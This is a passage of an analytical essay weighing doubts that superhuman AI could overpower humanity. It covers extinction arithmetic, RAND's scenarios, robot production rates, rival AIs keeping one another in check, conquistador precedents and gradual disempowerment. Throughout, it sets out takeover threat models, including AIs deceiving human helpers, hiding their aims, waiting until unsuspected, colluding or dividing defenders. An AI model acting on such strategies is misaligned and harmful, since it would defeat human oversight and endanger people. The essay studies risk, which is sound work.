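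The number depends heavily on the assumptions. The report's central estimate of the computing power needed to run each copy is about ten times higher, which would reduce the total to 30 million copies if training took the same amount of computing power. Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions together would give a higher number, because they also include much more computing power for training. Even a vast number of mediocre AIs might also never do the work of a few excellent ones. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

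Three hundred million AI experts wouldn't automatically defeat everyone else. The United States has more people than that and couldn't conquer the world. Karnofsky's argument relies on the copies being able to earn money, rent more computers and make their own software more efficient, until there were billions of them. They could also pay or deceive human allies into buying property where they could work safely. He assumes that the AIs would work together against humans, and argues that if they do, rival AIs won't keep the peace as some people expect.

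Still, the argument shows that the limits doubt, as people usually state it, doesn't establish that humanity is safe. Even if intelligence beyond the human level is nearly useless, humanity could lose to a very large number of human-level minds. Chaos wouldn't prevent this, since the copies would only have to predict the world as well as human experts do. The claims about experiments and resources hold up better, because 300 million scientists with no laboratories or legal rights would be in a weak position at first.

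Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that the returns to intelligence diminish but still warns of catastrophe. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a powerful AI that has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at those speeds would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, which is less than Karnofsky's figure but still an enormous workforce.

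Amodei adds that the slowness of the physical world may limit such a system. To an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a human, a three-day experiment would feel like 300 days of waiting. It could use that time to plan the next experiment carefully, and so learn more from each one than human scientists do, but it couldn't get the result any sooner.

Diminishing returns to intelligence are therefore compatible with both high and low estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. Someone who bases a low estimate on them also has to believe that millions of fast, expert minds would fail to get enough money, machines and human help to overpower humanity.

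## Would physical and logistical limits stop a hostile AI?

Expert-level AIs need people or machines to do anything outside a computer, no matter how many of them a developer can run. The argument that this need would stop a hostile AI usually combines three claims: killing everyone is extremely hard, AI depends on industries that humans run, and replacing those humans with robots would take a long time.

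### Killing everyone

The 2022 tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Suppose a series of disasters each kills 90% of the people still alive. Starting from 8 billion, six of them leave:

8,000,000,000 ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000

Even six such disasters in a row would not quite cause extinction. The first would kill 7.2 billion people and the sixth only 72,000, but each would cut the population by a factor of ten. On this logarithmic scale, a catastrophe that kills 60% of humanity is only about 6% of the way to extinction.

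The tournament teams quoted by Hadshar suggested many groups who might be the last survivors. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes, who need nothing from the rest of the world, number about ten thousand people, twice the extinction threshold. In the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptic Ike estimated that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live in rural areas and grow their own food. If only they survived, reaching the threshold would still take more than three further disasters of the same severity.

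Several teams thought an AI wouldn't bother to wipe out humanity. One said that tracking down enough people would be "incredibly resource intensive", so an AI would do it only if it wanted extinction for its own sake. Another asked why an AI would fight over the Earth's resources when there are far more in space.

The teams also expected people to fight back. One imagined that if an AI tried to gain control of chip supplies, mines and robot factories so that it could kill everyone, the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other powers would probably try to destroy whatever it was building. Ash, another skeptic in the 2023 study, argued that people are adaptable and widely spread, so an attack would have to be extremely fast to kill them all.

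These arguments make extinction by a series of attacks look very difficult, but the six disasters wouldn't be independent. One AI might cause them all, and the first would destroy many of the armies and governments that could prevent the next. The survivors would be easier to defeat, although finding them would be harder.

Remoteness also wouldn't protect people from a change to the whole planet. Some tournament teams imagined an AI that altered the atmosphere or cooled the climate to suit its machines, killing people as a side effect without having to find them. Such changes would affect even Iqaluit, a town in northern Canada that is hard to reach by land and that one skeptic expected to survive.

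Riley, one of the worried participants, thought that killing everyone would take a very advanced civilization few resources, perhaps no more than the equivalent of a small laboratory. The skeptics had reason to want evidence for this, and Riley gave none. But they mostly judged the difficulty by present technology, and killing everyone could become much easier by 2100.

### RAND's search for a counterexample

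In May 2025, RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, released *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse that left survivors.

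The team considered how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. Nuclear war looked the least likely of the three to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter.

The researchers considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, completing four of the six steps in the arithmetic above. They could not rule out a deliberate attack that killed even more, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

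They concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move toward the poles. But if an AI could secretly organize the large-scale manufacture of much more powerful greenhouse gases, it might leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

For any of these plans to work, the AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
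- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without humans, since it would have to finish the job after society began to collapse

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI missing any of the four would fail, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. They also thought developers could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

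The researchers started out skeptical but couldn't rule out two kinds of threat. They gave no probability, and "very hard" could mean a chance of one in twenty or one in a million. They also studied only threats that people already understand, so we can learn little from their results about weapons that a superhuman AI might invent.

RAND's requirements for extinction are stricter than those for taking control. An AI that runs key physical systems and has human helpers would have much of what it needs to overpower humanity, even if it could not kill the last few thousand people. The Sociable, a technology news site, reports that the study found AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

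### An AI that still needs people

Any AI that might exist soon would have serious difficulty operating without humans. A data center needs constant electricity and, over the years, new chips, pumps and transformers. The chips come from factories that need pure chemicals and precise machine tools, which depend on mines, refineries and other factories. People work at every stage. An AI that killed everyone would have to run on whatever spare parts and fuel were left.

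Automating most of this work wouldn't be enough for an AI to survive without humans. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers an economy in which machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks. That economy could grow about twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people whose jobs had been automated could do the remaining tasks. An AI could become very rich in such an economy, but if it killed those people, nobody would do the remaining tasks, and everything that relied on them would stop.

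However, a hostile AI would have to replace much less than the whole human economy, because AI doesn't need food, homes, schools or hospitals. Binder describes an automated economy that uses robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes to produce mainly machinery, materials, energy and more factories, with no human labor and nothing from the rest of the economy. Binder expects cheap oil to run out but thinks there are enough minerals for an economy far larger than today's.

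Whether robots could do the work depends partly on who controls them. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery. Binder concludes that machines have long been physically capable of skilled work and mainly lacked a competent controller. If so, an AI that matched humans at cognitive work would by itself remove much of the robotics bottleneck, though someone would still have to build enough robots.

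Until then, AI can act through people. Vincent, a worried participant in the 2023 study, argued that an AI that was worse than humans at moving around could still be extremely destructive if it was good enough at hacking and manipulating people. It could also use equipment that people had willingly given it. Some tournament teams expected people to keep AI out of critical systems because of the danger, while others thought the efficiency gains would be too tempting.

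Humans depend on these industries too. One tournament team thought an AI could do major harm just by gaining strong control of supply chains, and cited the disruption during COVID. In an open standoff, people might have the advantage, because they can live on stored food for a while but a data center stops working soon after it loses power. But people would have to know which data centers to cut off and be willing to lose everything else that ran on them.

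An AI's need for human labor would also protect only the people whose labor it needed. If machines did 19 of every 20 tasks, the AI would have a strong reason to keep enough people alive to do the rest, but no similar reason to spare everyone else. It would not have to leave the workers free, either. One tournament team suggested that AIs would be more likely to control humans than destroy them "because humans could be seen as a resource".

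### How long would the robots take?

Annual robot production must double about ten times to grow a thousandfold. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates production in 2025 and its recent doubling time. The last column shows how long a thousandfold increase would take if each trend continued.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
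|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 27 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 35 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 81 years |

The slowest rows matter less because most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, and a hostile AI would have little use for 33 billion new ones a year. A thousandfold increase in humanoids, to 16 million a year, would be much more useful to it. But the humanoid trend is the least reliable, because it starts from a tiny number. Denain and Rivière add that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing.

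The trend has continued so far in 2026. Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives a total for the first half of the year. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that this total is up almost 300% on a year earlier, which is nearly four times as many, or about two doublings in a year. Other counts vary widely. ChinaTechNews also cites 19,100 worldwide and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes an even higher figure from the head of a Chinese industry body.

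Factories and parts will probably slow this growth. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Humanoids also need reducers, precise gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million reducers of one important type each year. A typical humanoid needs six, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year until suppliers expand.

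Denain and Rivière estimated how many humanoid robots the world could make if robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly feasible, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. A thousandfold increase over 2025 production would therefore probably take longer than five years, even with that demand.

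But their estimates assume that humans run the expansion, and leave out robots that build more robots, which Binder's calculation includes. It uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the machines and buildings each industry owned. If robots can replace workers, these industries can produce everything they need, including their own workforce. Binder uses the tables to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could then expand together, and finds that output could double roughly once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Ten doublings would take about 10 to 20 years.

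The first few years would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production still rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The calculation assumes no new technology, so it probably underestimates how fast growth would be with superhuman AI.

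Binder also assumes peace. People build the first automated factories because they expect to profit, and nobody bombs the power stations. An AI openly at war would lose those advantages, so Binder's growth rates describe what it could gain by cooperating, or appearing to cooperate, with humans. Pascal, a worried participant in the 2023 study, imagined a similar scenario in which AI first raises economic growth to 15% a year, then to more than 100% within another one to ten years. After a further one to ten years, it has won enough public support to reshape where people live and is able to cause an existential catastrophe. Growth of 100% a year equals Binder's yearly doubling.

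A shortage of robots is therefore a good reason for a very low estimate for the next few years, but a much weaker one for the rest of the century. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI did rise with the deadline, from 0.0001% by 2030 to 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, forecasters answered a survey in which they had to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. The superforecasters apparently thought that time mattered a lot even after such AI had arrived.

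But the survey defined artificial general intelligence as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or that changes the world to a similar degree. AI that can replace all human labor no longer depends on human workers. If the superforecasters took the definition literally, their 1% estimate must rest mainly on other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone or doubt that AI would want to. Similarly, most skeptics in the 2023 study said a robotics milestone by 2030 wouldn't change their estimates.

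### Would scarce computing power help?

Some people expect a shortage of computing power, not of robots, to slow AI down. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had given one of the highest estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI keeps improving AI on a fixed supply of computers, as in Tadepalli's model, but the feedback is strong enough to bring perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

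Erdil thought there was too little evidence to expect this, and gave it a 10 to 20% chance of happening within three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027.

Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation between the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses one reason computing power might be a bottleneck. Some breakthroughs, including the transformer design behind modern language models, bring large benefits only in large systems, so automated researchers with little computing power for experiments might miss the best ideas. But Davidson argues that a software explosion would continue despite a shortage of data, and even if AI did well in the laboratory but poorly in the real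 world. Such an explosion would also be harder to govern than one that required new chips and factories, because it would happen faster.

Erdil's doubt is mostly about when superhuman AI will arrive, not about whether people could defeat it. It even weakens the argument from scarce robots, because the later superhuman AI arrives, the more robots there will be for it to use. On current trends, Denain and Rivière expect about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. Even if production then doubled only every two years, by the end of 2040 it would be about 90 times higher:

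200,000 × 2^(13÷2) ≈ 18 million a year

An AI that became superhuman in 2027 would depend on people for almost all physical work, but one that became superhuman in 2040 might not. Someone with a low estimate of AI catastrophe who expects slow AI progress therefore can't assume that superhuman AI will arrive in a world with as few robots as today's.

### If the aim is control

At the start of the debate, Patel described Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he didn't expect everyone to be dead that soon. He did think that unless AI companies slowed down substantially, people would probably lose control and misaligned AIs would be "running the show".

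The population arithmetic has almost no bearing on whether humanity loses control, since a government can control a country without knowing where its most isolated people live. Losing control could also make extinction easier to cause. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND study, argued that whoever controls a population can make some of its members kill the others, as many historical genocides have shown. The commenter added that the AI would be in "no hurry", since it could stay in control for as long as it liked. This assumes that its control would be permanent, which is doubtful while it still relies on human workers.

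That reliance gives people some power even after an AI has taken control, because they could refuse to work or sabotage the machines. But dictators also depend on millions of workers, and many have stayed in power for decades. To strike against an AI, people would have to know they were working for it, and many might not know if it secretly controlled ordinary companies. They would also have to stop work together before it could punish or replace them.

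Automation would gradually take this power away. Governments have long needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder argues that this has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people. An AI with its own robots, mines and power stations would need people even less, and people might have built most of these for it. Banning the robots in one country might not help for long, since Binder expects other countries to build them for profit and military advantage.

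Slow construction is still an obstacle for an AI trying to take control, but the same delays affect the defenders. One tournament team pointed out that AI might help design vaccines and anti-drone defenses, but vaccines take time to mass-produce and anti-drone weapons lag years behind the drones. An AI that attacked by surprise could have its weapons ready while people were still building their defenses.

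How much the delays help people therefore depends largely on whether the AI can wait. If its developers are about to discover its aims or replace it, it has to act with the robots and human helpers it already has. In 2026, it would have at most tens of thousands of humanoid robots to use against the world's armies, and most of those robots can't do much useful work. But if nobody suspects the AI, each year it waits, it will have more robots to use, and more power stations and factories that can run without people.

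## Would many AI systems keep one another in check?

An AI that waited until it had more robots would also be giving other AI systems time to improve. Some of them would work for rival companies or governments, and people who hold the balance doubt expect them to stop any one AI from taking over. For this to keep humanity safe, three claims all have to be true:

1. No system gets so far ahead that the others together can't stop it.
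2. The systems' interests differ enough to keep them from joining forces.
3. Their rivalry protects humans as well as the systems themselves.

Someone who is 80% sure of each claim and treats them as independent should be only about 51% sure of all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The claim about protecting humans is easy to overlook. For decades, the United States and the Soviet Union kept each other from ruling the world, but that did little to protect people in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

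### Why rivals might keep the peace

In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, a worried participant called Stella gave the fullest version of the argument that many AI systems might keep one another in check. Stella described a superintelligent AI that might be unable to break into military computers because many AIs nearly as capable had an interest in keeping it out. For example, an AI that ran a profitable company would lose a lot if the economy collapsed, whether or not it cared about people.

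The economist Robin Hanson argues in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023) that competition might keep AIs law-abiding. He expects many organizations to supply many AIs, with several similarly able competitors in each field. A company whose AI misbehaves loses customers and may have to pay damages, so it has good reason to test its systems. Hanson compares the worst failures to military coups and to managers stealing from a firm's owners, events that rarely threaten the rest of the world.

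Hanson accepts that a coalition of AIs might seize human property, and that most humans might then be killed or starve. But any group that briefly has the most force could try something similar. Working adults, for example, could kill all the retirees and take their savings. Hanson thinks people are mainly deterred by fear of punishment, and by fear that one such revolution would make it easier for the next one to target the winners. AIs could have the same fears even if they felt no affection for humans.

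The comparison with retirees makes the argument look stronger than it is. Workers expect to grow old, so they gain from a rule that protects old people, but no AI will become human. An AI might still want a rule that protects the weak if it expected newer models to overtake it. But if the AIs could agree on a rule that covered only themselves, it would have less reason to include humans.

### If the defenders have better technology too

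In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In the darker one, an AI called Consensus-1 fills prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He notes that the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters, germ-killing lamps and virus sensors in people's buildings.

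Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune defenses by 1.5:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

If each patient would otherwise have infected 15 others, the average would fall to 15 ÷ 18, or about 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink. A weapon designed to get past these defenses could spread more easily, and Buterin admits that a biological war with AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he thinks the defenses don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already has a powerful position may not risk it on an attack that would probably fail at least partly.

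According to Buterin, this works only if Consensus-1 doesn't control every local security force, can't disable all their computers at once, and can't persuade people that they don't need defenses. He is optimistic about the computers because, if everyone has AI that is excellent at finding bugs, developers can fix them before releasing their software. Like LeCun, he relies on personal AI assistants to protect people from persuasion, though he assumes the assistants would be slightly less intelligent than the persuader. Hanson argues in Quillette that advertisers have long been able to outwit individuals, and that hearing from many competing persuaders is what protects people, if anything does.

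Kokotajlo posted a copy of Buterin's essay for discussion, and some people who replied doubted that defenses would arrive in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people with a high estimate of AI catastrophe, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged. This is a fair example of defense lagging behind harm, though governments would probably spend more to protect their armies than companies have spent to protect a few vulnerable users.

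Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that good defenses could prevent a sudden, total victory, and suspects that a real conflict would be messier than the scenario depicts. But he thinks humanity would still lose. France would need more than a power grid that no AI can hack, because it would also have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

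### How large would a hostile coalition need to be?

A simple model shows how much depends on whether attack is easier than defense. Suppose one unit of capability used for attack can overcome *r* units used for defense. If hostile AIs have a share *h* of all capability and everyone else defends, the attackers win when:

r × h > 1 − h, which means h > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

| Value of attack relative to defense (*r*) | Share that the attackers must exceed |
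|---|---|
| One third | 75% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

These numbers are only illustrative, and the true ratio probably differs between kinds of conflict. Buterin expects defenders to eventually have the advantage in software, while Kokotajlo thinks attack generally beats defense with AI. Even a large majority of friendly AIs may not be enough if one engineered virus can undo the work of a hundred laboratories.

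The model also assumes that everyone who isn't attacking helps to defend. Suppose five equally capable AIs each have 20% of the total, and *r* is 3. One attacker has an effective strength of 60, which isn't enough to beat the other four's combined 80. But if two of those four stay neutral, the defenders have only 40 and the attacker wins. The balance can therefore fail without a conspiracy if some AIs or their owners choose to stay out of the fight.

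### When a few months matter

Whether one developer can pull far ahead depends on how fast AI is improving and how many months the lead lasts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead gets larger. The worst case is a sudden leap, perhaps from a discovery in nanotechnology, that lets whoever makes it find all the other improvements first.

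If capability doubles every *D* months, a developer *L* months ahead of a rival has 2^(L ÷ D) times the rival's capability. The table applies this formula to a leader with four rivals, all equally far behind.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's share with a three-month lead | Leader's share with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 23% | 26% |
| 6 months | 26% | 33% |
| 3 months | 33% | 50% |
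| 1 month | 67% | 94% |

If attack is worth three times as much as defense, the leader needs more than 25%. A three-month lead falls just short of that when capability doubles every year, but far exceeds it when capability doubles every month. A lead that looks harmless today could therefore become decisive if AI began to speed up its own development.

Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would be too large to overcome, and would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout such a speed-up. Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher, replied that a six-month lead seems fine because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. If Davidson is right, the defenders have time to catch up, but his argument depends on the doubt that an AI could quickly overcome physical bottlenecks. Someone who thinks an AI could win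 quickly with software and human helpers can't rely on it.

One participant in the discussion cited evidence from 2025 that the leading AI companies were close together. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and xAI's Grok 4 came out within three months of one another, and all had begun to make progress on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test. This modestly supports the claim that nobody gets far ahead. But release dates don't show how good a company's unreleased models are, and the gap may not stay small once AI can automate AI research.

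Hanson also argues that history favors a broad advance, because in earlier economic transitions large parts of the world took off together, rather than one tiny part wiping out the rest. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to one of his essays, quotes his forecast that the world economy will probably go through another transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months. But if it doubled every three months, a rival six months behind would have only a quarter of the leader's output, so small differences in timing would matter much more than they did before the transition.

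A leader could also widen its lead. Kokotajlo imagines the top AI companies buying their competitors, partnering with them or driving them out of business with better products, all of which could be legal. He also expects companies that work to make their AI trustworthy to fall more than three months behind those that don't. The market could then have several strong competitors, none with AI that would defend people.

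### Rivals with the same flaw

A million copies of one model may count as a single competitor, because if the model has a hidden aim, all the copies may share it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how someone might build an AI with a secret loyalty to one person, and warns that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. An unintended flaw could spread through a workforce in the same way.

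Buying from several companies might not solve this. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in reply to Buterin that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Suppose each of five developers has a 50% chance of producing AI that would turn against humans. The chance that all five produce such AI is about 3% (0.5⁵) if the outcomes are independent, but 50% if they all depend on whether the usual training method works.

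Demski also noted that AI would have to invent most of the defenses Buterin describes. If the best AIs were all on the same side, they could fail to produce the one device that would stop them, or produce a poor version of it.

AIs with the same flaw won't necessarily be allies. Two AIs that each want to own all the world's factories are rivals, but they could work together if they both just wanted the world covered with factories, no matter who owned them. The argument that many AIs would keep one another in check depends on their wanting different things for the world, or each wanting the same thing for itself, and having many developers doesn't guarantee either.

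Davidson argued that Buterin's essay should make people more hopeful about a world in which only one laboratory learns to make its AI safe, because that laboratory's AI could protect everyone. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, suggested that governments could buy military AI from several companies, so that different units ran on different systems. But in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, Stella pointed out that an AI that is safe only because its developers have restricted what it can do probably can't stop a dangerous AI without such restrictions.

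### A deal that leaves humans out

Even AIs that want different things may prefer bargaining to fighting. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that AIs could coordinate without including humans. They might jointly build a successor that pursues a combination of their goals, or even fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (Bayesian Investor, 2022) describes the ideal deal from an AI's point of view. The AIs read one another's code, negotiate how much control over the future each can expect, and adopt a shared goal that reflects the agreement. Humans couldn't take part on the same terms, because nobody can inspect a human mind that way.

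Some people discussing Buterin's essay thought an AI might do better by making a deal with humans. If three hostile AIs overthrew humanity and split everything equally, each would get a third. One of them might instead help humans defeat the other two in exchange for 80%. Thane Ruthenis answered that humans couldn't enforce such a deal or check that the AI meant to honor it. Any tool the AI gave them for this purpose might contain a trick.

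Davidson thought humans had some advantages as partners. They can make promises through courts they are already committed to upholding, whereas AIs plotting a coup plan to break the law and lie, which gives them less reason to trust one another. Revolutionaries often turn on each other after they win. A single AI could also expose the plot. If ten AIs were in it and each had a 10% chance of informing on the others, the secret would survive only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

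Finnveden replied that the AIs wouldn't need to trust one another's promises if they arranged for each to keep some power after the takeover. He also doubted that humans would credibly offer an AI a large share of future resources, or could tell which of several superhuman AIs was telling the truth about the others. Davidson agreed that very capable AIs would probably learn to pursue useful deals, while humans might well fail to. But he thought an AI with modest wants might accept a small offer, which a few people could make without the agreement of all humanity.

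The law could make such offers more believable. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue that current law traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, no matter what the other side does, even though both would gain from peace. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. The two sides could then make many small trades, and a side that attacked would lose the benefits of future trade.

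This reasoning supports Hanson's view that commerce can keep the peace, but only if trading with humans is worth more to the AIs than the land, energy and machines they could take. As AIs get better at every kind of work, they will need less from humans, while the land stays just as useful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways.

Even if AIs failed to agree with one another, people would not necessarily be safer. Researchers who study groups of AI agents worry about conflict and miscoordination as well as collusion, and a war between two AIs could kill many humans without either side intending it. Experiments can show how readily today's agents cooperate or collude, but not what much stronger AIs would do if a joint attack could succeed.

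### Cortés and his allies

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three similar conquests to challenge the assumption that an attacker needs more power than everyone else combined. In one of them, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer an empire of several million. He found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault on the capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so the Spaniards were at most about 1% of the army. Afterwards they broke their treaties and ruled their allies too.

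Francisco Pizarro attacked the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers, took its emperor hostage and ruled through a series of puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In all three cases, the invaders found the allies they needed because the defenders were divided.

The invaders weren't united either. Cortés was acting illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought each other in a civil war. Kokotajlo concludes that AIs might also be able to conquer the world while competing fiercely with one another. A comment on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* applies the point to humans, noting that European powers fought each other but often cut their native allies out of the final deal.

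Disease is the most obvious rival explanation for these conquests. Smallpox killed many people on both sides during the war in Mexico, and the Inca empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. After readers pointed this out, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos. He withdrew it after reading three long history books, and said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion hadn't changed. Afonso's victories involved neither plague nor civil war, but he wanted only the ports rather than the empires around them.

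The Aztecs and Incas also had no allies with steel armor, horses and guns. People who hold the balance doubt expect humanity to have AIs nearly as good as the attacker's. Afonso's wars are a closer match, because in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo attributes part of the invaders' success to experience. Pizarro probably learned from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been conquering ports and building forts for more than a century. No AI would have experience of taking over the world, though it might make up for that with intelligence.

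Kokotajlo chose these cases because small forces won, so we can't use them to estimate how often that happens. But they do show that an attacker's starting share of power can be a poor guide to the outcome. An AI with 5% of the world's capability could offer one country help against another, as Cortés did with the Aztecs' enemies, and soon have a much larger share on its side.

### Losing influence without a takeover

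All three claims behind the balance doubt could be true in a war without preventing gradual disempowerment, in which humans hand over power peacefully. Competition could even speed this up. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI make the decisions, and a general who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. Companies and generals therefore have a good reason to hand over more control, even if nearly everyone would prefer that nobody did.

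Hanson concedes much of this in Quillette. He thinks AIs might slowly gain more of the world's wealth, perhaps because they are more patient or more productive than people. They could also take advantage of owners who can't follow what they are doing, as human managers sometimes do. However, he says economists have found no evidence that this problem grows with the difference in intelligence. Humans might live comfortably but no longer be central to running civilization.

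Suppose AIs own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while human wealth grows by 5%. The two become equal after *t* years, when:

(1.20 ÷ 1.05)^t = 99, so t ≈ 34

By then humans are about five times as rich as they were at the start, and nobody has stolen anything from them. But AIs own half of all wealth, and their share is still rising.

Some humans might also benefit far more than others. Hanson expects copying to keep AI wages close to the cost of running an AI, so much of the gain would go to whoever owns the hardware, energy and land that AIs use. If the change came suddenly, most other people would lose their ability to earn a living and might starve without charity. He proposes insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if AI suddenly took most jobs.

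Insurance could keep people fed, but it wouldn't restore their influence. It would also depend on courts and governments continuing to enforce human property rights after AIs were doing most of the work in those institutions. Hanson doesn't regard a smaller role for humans as a disaster if AIs earn their position under the same rules people follow now. Someone who agrees can accept gradual disempowerment and still consider catastrophe unlikely.

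## Are the doubts separate reasons or products of a wider skepticism?

Limits, bottlenecks and rival AIs are different reasons to doubt that superhuman AI could overpower humanity. Several unrelated facts about the world may happen to protect humanity. Or some people may expect most dramatic predictions to fail, and use whichever argument fits each prediction. Which explanation is right affects how much a low estimate of catastrophe should rise when one of the doubts turns out to be wrong.

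### What each answer predicts

If the doubts are separate reasons, a person's estimate of AI catastrophe should rise when they give up one doubt, and people should hold the doubts in different combinations. Someone might expect rival AIs to restrain one another, for example, but also expect robots to be plentiful soon. If the doubts come from one outlook, people who hold one should usually hold the others and give low estimates of other catastrophes too. Someone who gives up one doubt should also tend to replace it with another.

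Suppose again that a low estimator gives each doubt a 70% chance of being right, and thinks a hostile AI would win only if all three are wrong. If the doubts are independent, the AI's chance of winning rises in steps as evidence refutes them one by one:

2.7% → 9% → 30% → 100%

If the three doubts are either all true or all false, the chance starts at 30%, and refuting any one of them raises it to 100%. A shared outlook can therefore make a consistent person change their mind very quickly, but someone who keeps the outlook after losing the argument will hardly change their estimate.

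Doubts can also go together for good reasons. Davidson's argument that a six-month lead is safe relies on the time it takes to build things, so anyone who accepts it must also hold a version of the bottleneck doubt. The outlook behind a set of doubts can be right, too. Expecting slow change is sensible in many fields, whether or not it works for AI.

### If artificial general intelligence arrives

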